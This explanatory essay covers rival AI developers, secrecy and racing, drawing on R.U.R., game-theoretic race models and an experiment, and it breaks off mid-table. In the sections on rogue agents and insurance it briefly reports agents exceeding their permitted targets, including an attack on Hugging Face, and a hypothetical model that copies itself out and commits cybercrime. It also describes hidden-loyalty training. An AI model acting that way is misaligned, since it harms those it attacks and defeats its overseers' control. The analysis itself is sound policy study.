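# Rival AI developers, competing agents and the harms of building them in secret

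## What does it mean for rivals to build competing agents in secret?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can act with little human supervision. They usually keep secret how they trained a system, sometimes what it can do, and occasionally that it exists. Competition may push developers to skimp on safety, and secrecy may stop outsiders from noticing in time. Neither is bad in itself, since competition lowers prices and a company can have good reasons to keep a powerful tool, or the knowledge of how to build one, from people who would misuse it.

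The idea is about a century old. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (English edition 1923), gave English the word "robot". It is set on an island where a single company makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter and ships them to buyers all over the world. The robots pass for people, and a visitor, Helena Glory, mistakes the manager's robot typist for a human. The manager, Harry Domin, shows his guests "only certain things" because the manufacture is "a secret process".

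By the second act, ten years later, governments have turned Robots into soldiers and people have stopped having children. Dr Gall, the company's chief physiologist, explains that production continues because the shareholders refuse the universities' petitions for limits, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers everywhere are "ordering Robots like mad". Then the Robots revolt, and an organisation of Robots at Havre appeals to Robots throughout the world. Domin, who wrongly believes that the revolt has already failed, decides to make sure that Robots can never again unite against people. He plans to build a factory in every country, each producing "National Robots" of a different colour and language. The company would egg them on so that "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark". He never gets to try this, because within minutes he learns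 that the revolt has succeeded, and Čapek leaves open whether agents that hated one another would spare the people around them.

The company's other protection is its secret process for making Robots. Rossum, the inventor, left a manuscript describing it, and Domin plans to sail away with the manuscript and wait until the Robots, unable to make more of themselves, come begging. Gall calls it "our trump card". But Helena, now Domin's wife, burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory. Gall cannot reconstruct the formula from memory, so the directors have nothing left to bargain with. The Robots win, but without the formula they face extinction within twenty years.

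Gall has also kept a secret from his fellow directors. For three years, at Helena's urging, he has altered a few hundred Robots to make them more human, and he blames these changes for the revolt. Busman, who runs the commercial side, calculates that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of Robots instead, adding that "it's the demand that controls the output". The ratio supports Busman's explanation, but the Robots' leader, Radius, is one of those Gall altered.

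The play is a poor guide to the present in one respect. A single company would have owned all of Domin's national factories and could have decided how hostile to make their robots to one another. Today's rivals are separate companies under separate governments, and none of them controls how the others build their agents.

### The scenario in present-day terms

The nearest thing to a Robot today is an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent, but the model (the trained program) underneath it becomes one when somebody gives it tools and a task and lets it keep working.

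A calculation in OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* shows how much the number of steps matters. If an agent gets 15% of its steps wrong and any error ruins the task, it will finish a twenty-step task less than 4% of the time (0.85 to the power of 20 is about 0.039). With a 5% error rate, it will finish about 36% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, which is too pessimistic for real agents, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can make people willing to leave an agent unsupervised. Many people now do, and Tencent, the Chinese internet company, claims more than 10 million daily users for its agent WorkBuddy, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

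A humanlike agent is one that people may mistake for a person or treat as one because of its body (a humanoid robot) or its conversation (a companion chatbot). Some products are a bit of both. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, launched a lifelike full-size humanoid called the U1 in June 2026, at prices from 119,800 yuan (roughly $18,000). A commenter quoted in TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* called it an expensive chat companion.

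A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was co-founded by Dario Amodei, who came from OpenAI.

Such a company most needs to guard its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model. Weights are the closest equivalent to Rossum's manuscript, but burning one set achieves very little because anyone who has them can copy them. Some developers give them away. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, along with a technical report, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that developers anywhere may download, run and adapt it. (Xinhua is China's state news agency and presents this as a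 national achievement.) Other developers keep the weights and sell access, as with all eight November 2026 releases in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Seven of these are American and one is from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, which had promised as recently as August to open the weights of an earlier flagship.

A competitor without the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* explains that some developers now make this harder by obscuring the reasoning their models write before answering. Developers also have a legal reason to say little, because trade secret law protects valuable business information only while its owner keeps it confidential. A developer that talks too freely may lose that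 protection.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, often before or without public release. It creates a deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to observe it. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. During the lag, outsiders cannot check whether a company is following its own framework unless it gives an outside evaluator access.

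A race is competition in which arriving first brings a large advantage, so a developer that spends time on safety risks losing that advantage. Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than the safety measures meant to contain them. Plenty of competition is not a race in this sense. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it priced it a fifth lower than the previous version, and a price cut does not by itself reduce the time spent on testing.

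### Secret, unlicensed and rogue

In public debate, people tend not to distinguish between secret systems, unlicensed systems, rogue developers and rogue agents, though they should.

A system is secret when its developer withholds its existence, or some important fact about it, from people outside. One example is the first Claude, which Anthropic trained in early 2022 and later said it had held back from the public to do safety research. Republic World's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reports that rumours of the project reached OpenAI in mid-November, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could, and that ChatGPT came out on 30 November. It adds that OpenAI had earlier considered launching a chat assistant the following March, so the rumour may have brought the release forward by three or four months. This account rests largely on unnamed insiders.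 If they are right, OpenAI hurried because it heard about a system that Anthropic was holding back out of caution, and would not have done so if the secret had been kept.

A system is unlicensed if someone built, copied or released it without permission that a law, contract or internal rule required. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to a US Senate committee accusing Alibaba of "illicitly" trying to extract Claude's abilities, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026). This is an allegation, but if Alibaba did train a model this way, the model would be unlicensed even if Alibaba publicised it.

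A rogue developer builds in defiance of rules; secrecy alone does not make a developer rogue. Dr Gall is an example. A colleague points out that he "was under certain obligations", and Gall concedes that he had to reckon with the possible consequences. A hypothetical modern example is a laboratory that keeps training a model after its regulator has ordered it to stop.

A rogue agent acts outside what its developer authorised, and the developer may be law-abiding. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models on a single test, and I would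 not assume that Astra's result holds in other settings.

Any combination of these labels can apply to a system. Gall's altered Robots are secret, unlicensed, the work of a rogue developer and, once they revolt, rogue agents, while the first Claude was only secret. An obedient agent can still be dangerous. Čapek's Robot soldiers kill seven hundred thousand civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and nothing about them is rogue in the sense used here. These problems also need different remedies. A licensing law does little about an agent that escapes its limits inside a licensed company, and making agents more obedient doesn't stop a company from ignoring the law.

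### Degrees of secrecy

How much a secret matters depends on what the developer hides and from whom. A developer can hide any of five things, and what outsiders can do in response depends on which one it hides.

| What the developer hides | Example | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The system's existence | Claude for most of 2022 | Act on rumours |
| Its capabilities | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max Preview, which came out with no size and no test scores | Get access and test it themselves |
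| Its training | Rossum's process, unknown to the buyers of his Robots | Study its behaviour without knowing the cause |
| Its purpose | An invented purchasing assistant that quietly favours its maker's subsidiary | Look for a pattern in its decisions |
| Its maker | An invented trading agent that runs on rented servers under a false company name | Block it, with nobody to hold responsible |

The purchasing assistant has what researchers call a hidden loyalty, meaning that it has been trained to serve a particular person or group without its users and overseers knowing. The case is awkward because the system may be sold openly, with good test scores and a famous name, while the most important fact about it, whom it serves, stays hidden.

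A developer may hide its work from rivals, regulators, users, or its own staff or board. Hiding a training method from rivals is ordinary business, and the developer can still disclose it to the state. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in June 2026, it filed its papers confidentially with US regulators, so the regulators could read them but OpenAI could not. Developers could in principle treat facts about their models the same way. Hiding a system's existence from a regulator is more serious, since officials cannot ask about something they have never heard of. Hiding it from the company's own board, as Gall did for three years, is arguably worse still, because the people with the authority to stop the project do not know it exists.

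Limiting access to a model differs from keeping it secret. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its price, but sells it only to organisations that pass its checks. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have long disagreed about how quickly to give the public access to new models. As the Los Angeles Times' *Battle of the AI brands* (2026) describes, OpenAI has historically favoured fast, free releases because it believes feedback from many users makes a model safer, while Anthropic has preferred to control who gets a new system first. Both positions have merit, since wide release exposes faults that a small group of testers would miss but also makes the system available to everyone who wants to abuse it.

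### The rivals at the end of 2026

The leading American model developers are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra), Google (the Gemini 4 series) and Meta. Their main Chinese competitors are Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Alibaba (Qwen4-Max), DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash), Tencent (Hy4), Baidu (Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview) and Zhipu AI (GLM-5.3). Chinese companies dominate humanoid robots: AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech accounted for about three quarters of world shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The best-known American makers are Tesla, whose Optimus production lines are now running, and Figure, which has built thousands of its current model, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026). Replika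 and Character.AI made companion chatbots familiar.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). The count doesn't show how much testing each model got, but outsiders have a lot of releases to keep up with.

How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It puts the lag at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September, and cites tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and the obstacles to distillation as reasons. The gap looked smaller when models could use tools, as agents do. OhmyNews reports that on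 Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by almost twenty points without tools, but led by 63.9 to 63.6 when both could search and run code. Anthropic's own table gives the newer Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% with tools, so the comparison with Opus 5 makes DeepSeek look closer to Anthropic than it is.

Competition in humanoid robots is mostly among Chinese firms, of which there are more than 140. AgiBot claimed 43.1% of the world market for the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Counterpoint puts its third-quarter share at 28.8%. Shipments are still small, at a little over 38,000 robots worldwide in nine months. Growth has come mainly from shops, amusement parks and public transport, while most factory and warehouse projects remain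 experimental. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admits that Optimus still struggles to complete varied tasks on its own.

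## In theory, do racing developers cut safety, and does secrecy make it worse?

In most formal models, developers cut safety if being first is worth enough to them. The models differ on whether secrecy makes this worse. In an early model, cited in most later ones, developers usually take more risks when they know more about each other. In a newer model, two developers can reliably hold back together only if neither can hide its progress for long. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, and those assumptions affect what developers should disclose.

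### A race that happens only once

The early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

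Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It would then win, and its payoff would be the chance that its own AI works, which is about s − D. If it stays behind instead, it gets (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Staying behind is at least as good when

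(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

So the leader can adopt a safety level of at most D/e (or full safety, if D is at least as large as e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set s as high as 0.4 without being undercut, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could still win by dropping to 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (half of 0.4). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would undercut it at just under 0.3, because losing would now be worth only 0.25. The chance of disaster would then rise to 70%. With enmity of 1 and the same lead, the leader can set s no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

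Both teams judge the danger correctly here. The leader still accepts a terrible risk because it would otherwise lose to a team that accepts a worse one. A bigger lead or less enmity would let the leader take less risk. When enmity (e) is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose full safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will give away a share of the prize. The prize then matters less to both the winner and the loser, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams regard the causes that receive it as only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader in the example can maintain safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise, which may be hard to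 guarantee if winning makes it very powerful.

Armstrong and colleagues then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas from round numbers that are not theirs.

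| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. With two such teams and µ = 2, giving up a percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by half a point, but also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where that team wins. These effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety. Once both teams know both capabilities, the leader can see exactly how much safety it can keep and still win. In three draws out of four, its lead is too small for it to keep full safety.

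But more knowledge can also reduce risk. In the race with low µ and low enmity, letting the teams see each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. A team that knows only that it is weak will gamble, but it has less need to if it can see that its rival is even weaker.

The kind of ignorance that works best in this model includes teams not knowing their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this was plausible because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is less plausible for companies that have since trained many generations of models. If a company knows roughly what it can do, whether it should also know what its rivals can do depends, in the model, on the details of the race. In the table, secrecy between rivals helps in one race, hurts in another and makes almost no difference with five teams.

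### A race that continues

Real developers release models all year round, so they choose their level of caution repeatedly, and each can watch the others and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, study a race of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The paper opens with Amodei's call that September for companies to pace the frontier.

In this model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. Firms cannot spend more on precautions, so cutting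 safety here means building capabilities beyond what anyone knows how to make safe.

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's, so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

The argument is simplest with a constant hazard λ, meaning that disaster strikes at the same rate whenever the leader is above the threshold. (If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.) Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but exposes the firms to the hazard λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm would rather they both race forever than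 both pace forever. Neither would then gain from an agreement to pace, and only racing is stable.

A leader may instead face a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than before because its rival no longer slows down with it. But it escapes the danger for a while, because the danger depends on the more capable firm, which is still the leader. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even against such a rival. Pacing is then stable, and permanent racing no longer is.

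Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable. Each firm will pace if it expects its rival to pace in response, and both do better that way, but each will race if it expects its rival to race regardless. In one example, a leader that slows down alone and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race from the start.

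The "low" risk in this model is low only from the firms' point of view. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms will race at a hazard of 0.4, or about a one-in-three chance of disaster within one unit of time. The firms consider only their own lost profits, not other people's losses. If they cared about those losses, they would find pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Faster progress in safety also helps, because pacing then requires giving up less growth.

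### How long can a firm hide its progress?

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag of length L. A new capability earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival until the firm deploys it. The assumption that unreleased systems are harmless is optimistic. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing too, and then races from that point on.

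A firm that cheats builds a lead of (1 − g)L during the L units of time before its rival notices. It keeps this lead for good, because the rival cannot go faster than full speed. P(0) is the value of pacing forever and B(L) is the value of cheating, both per unit of initial profit. Cheating is worth more when the lag is longer, so in the middle region pacing can survive only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P(0). Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

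A worked example makes this easier to see (the numbers are illustrative arithmetic on their formulas and do not come from the paper). Keep α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and let r = 3. Then

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating works out as

B(L) = (1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9, where x = exp(−2.4L).

The part with 2.4 is the cheat's profit while its rival is still pacing, and the part with 2.9 is its profit once both are racing. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives x ≈ 0.232 and L* ≈ 0.61. A firm that cheats for this long gets a lead of about 0.3. From then on, until a disaster, its profits are about 36% higher than if its rival had kept level. If the lag is any longer, the temptation to cheat is too great and the agreement fails.

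The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None (only racing is stable) |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Less secrecy is tolerable when the danger is smaller, because fear of disaster is part of what stops a firm from cheating. With less to fear, a shorter head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the tolerable lag by about 86%. A developer that made its systems somewhat safer might then also have to be more open, or its rivals would stop trusting it to pace.

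The model's unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount profits at 30% a year, one unit is ten years. The tolerable lag is then about six years at a yearly hazard of 9%, and ten or eleven months at 6%. Fudenberg and Koh do not fit the model to any real company, so these figures are not estimates of a safe lag for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the durations.

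Shortening the lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains stable at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their progress before release.

### Why the models disagree about secrecy

In the 2013 model, nobody can respond to a team that cuts safety, because the game ends once everyone has chosen. The leader can use information about a rival only to judge how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. In a continuing race, a firm can also use information to catch its rival speeding up and respond. A rival that expects this may not speed up.

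The two models also differ in what is secret. In the 2013 model, teams do not know how capable their rivals are, and capability is a matter of luck. The firms in the 2026 model know that they start out equally capable, but they can hide how they have behaved since. So it is consistent to think that developers should disclose less about how close the race is and more about how fast they are moving. An evaluator might confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how good its best model was, but pace and capability would be hard to separate in practice, since a company's pace is just the change in its capability.

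At present developers do something closer to the reverse. Benchmark scores show roughly who is ahead, but developers mostly keep the speed of their unreleased work private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge secret when enmity or capability is high, but add in a footnote that such secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement would need.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) take a position between these in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model states that want a powerful and dangerous military technology and trade safety against performance. As in the 2013 model, rivals' capabilities may be unknown, private or public, but here a state with a small lead may still lose. They call a race "decisive" when small leads bring large gains in the probability of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more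 dangerous. The 2013 model is an extreme case because the highest score always wins.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when capabilities are revealed, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and have reason to compete harder. In their formula, s = D/e, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity. With enmity of 0.5, learning that the gap is 0.5 lets the leader be completely safe, while learning that it is 0.2 leads to a 60% chance of disaster. Whether to publish capabilities therefore depends partly on what people would learn, which someone has to know before making the decision.

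The gap also affects the follower. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up, as long as it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. This is more encouraging than the 2013 model, in which the follower is always ready to undercut. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing. A leader that kept all its discoveries secret could not offer one.

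### Why most industries do not race to the bottom

One objection is that drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not generally sell untested drugs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were all at OpenAI at the time, argues that this is because companies in established industries have been made to bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue, regulators impose fines and industries police themselves. Together, these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people find acceptable.

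The same pressures exist for AI, but Askell and colleagues give several reasons to think they are weaker. Buyers and regulators cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and sometimes the developer can't either, because neural networks are so hard to interpret. Many of the victims would not be the company's customers. A company can also move to another country if one government is strict. And if a disaster is large enough, no company or insurer could pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters much less.

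They also question whether AI is a race at all. Arriving second has advantages, such as copying the pioneer's research and learning from its mistakes, and in some markets these outweigh the benefits of being first. There may also be no finish line, with companies just trying to stay ahead from year to year. All the models work somewhat differently if second place is nearly as good as first. In the 2013 model this would amount to low enmity, which means a leader can be safe with a small lead.

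Competition may make some products safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of accidents and separates those that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. When customers can judge safety and easily switch to a similar product, companies may compete by being safer, and may even spend more on safety than is efficient. An AI agent that ruins fewer tasks is a better product, and its maker has reason to advertise that. For accidents that hurt customers, it seems wrong to subtract safety from capability, as the 2013 model does, because safety helps a company win.

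This argument does not apply to harm that customers neither suffer nor see. In one case Trout considers, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer was using the model, so none could have switched to a safer one. Preventing such harm then depends more on liability, which is a limited deterrent because a company can lose no more than it owns. Studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause.

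Competition can lead developers to invest less in safety if safety research is expensive, must be paid for in advance and benefits rivals who did not fund it. A company's finances also affect how much care it takes. Owners may take too much care if they mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit, or too little if they mainly fear running out of money. There is little evidence on competition's effect. An early study found that firms in concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

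Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophes, so that a developer would pay regular premiums for risks it could otherwise ignore. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The remedy depends on the insurer knowing what the developer is doing, because an insurer cannot charge more for a dangerous project it has never heard of.

The industrial comparison weakens the simplest claim, that competition always reduces safety. But it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters that start with an unreleased system, the kind the race models are meant to describe.

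### How large might the effects be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three companies, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out what all of them stand to gain. In the model, racing companies reach the more advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set everyone's research at the level best for the companies jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

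The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgements about a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then set the model's reward for arriving early so that they would. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced this hard, and how large that reward would have to be to explain it, but it cannot show that they do race this hard.

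On these assumptions, companies have a strong incentive to race. Acting together, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25%, while a company acting alone would require a reduction of about 8.3%. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each company counts only its own third of the danger. The other 7.5 points arise because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to take the prize from its rivals. In the fitted model, a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

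The share of the catastrophe risk due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common-rule result. If he first makes each company count the full danger of its own research, the contest accounts for only 39% of that gap. The average is about 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest could make companies race as hard as Gan assumes. Someone who thinks the underlying danger is small should therefore not conclude much from this model.

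The common rule is also close to a pause, since it would leave 0.06% of computing power for capability research for nearly six years. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to that. If companies would accept a delay of at most twelve months, the best they could do is finish in 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75% but still much higher than 6%.

Adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe in the baseline, as it usually does in the 2013 model. Two companies take about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, using all the computing power they have left. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to about 54%, because in this model the faster research offsets part of the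 benefit of the extra safety work.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the coordinated pace on their own. No company could get ahead, because its rivals would have each discovery as soon as it did. And since every discovery would move everyone forward, each company would have to weigh all the danger its research created.

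This third kind of openness is about methods, whereas the 2013 model is about knowing how capable a rival is and the 2026 lag is about knowing how fast it is moving. A company could be open about its position and speed but keep its methods to itself, as most now do. Gan calls full publication an ideal. Companies that publish late get a head start, and companies that keep some research private can still race on it. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model also omits deliberate misuse, since Gan treats catastrophe as AI systems escaping control. It therefore gives little reason to publish to someone who mainly worries about terrorists with a capable model.

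### Is uncertainty more dangerous than speed?

In all these models, a developer causes disaster by going too fast or too carelessly. Another danger is that states might go to war because they misjudge each other's progress. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage (who also co-wrote the 2019 paper) disagree about which danger is greater. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better.

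Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AGI arrives. Progress toward AGI is harder for outsiders to see than missiles are, because it is buried in code, data and private computer clusters. A state that doesn't know what its rival has will tend to assume the worst, and may decide to strike before it falls further behind. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a quicker and more visible transition would shorten the dangerous period. AGI itself might then help by forecasting how each side would react to a blockade or a sanction.

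Uncertainty makes Kreps's states more aggressive because they can attack. In the 2013 model, teams can beat a rival only by finishing first, and a team that knows nothing about its rival has no particular reason to think that finishing first requires a gamble, so ignorance makes teams more careful. If sabotage or war is a serious possibility, the models above probably understate the harm of secrecy between states.

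Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because safety requires careful work and companies that are afraid of losing will not take the time to do it. He argues that companies are already cutting corners, and the next section looks at how they and the subjects of a racing experiment behave. He also says frontier companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A faster race would therefore let rivals get dangerous systems before anyone had made them safe.

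Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time for misunderstanding. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the long period of ambiguity that worries Kreps will not happen, and there is little to gain from speeding up further.

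Kreps's argument also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results, the scale of their training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not. Her reasoning does not support a fast race in secret, which would leave states guessing about systems that were improving more quickly. The editors of the collection suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competition makes such openness less likely.

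## What do experiments and the companies' own conduct show?

In an experimental race for money, players were more likely to take risks after their rival had done so. There is little public evidence, however, of a real AI developer dropping a safeguard because of a rival. Developers do hurry, and former employees have accused two companies of dismissing their safety warnings, but a company with no competitors may also hurry, to please investors or to save money. OpenAI has paused training and shelved a model without waiting for other developers to do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the bleakest versions of the race argument.

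### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers in an online game and asked each player to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know when it would end.

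The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

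The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the average length. The figures were calculated from the rules and do not come from the paper.

| What the players choose | Expected points, 10% maximum | Expected points, 60% maximum | Expected points, 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
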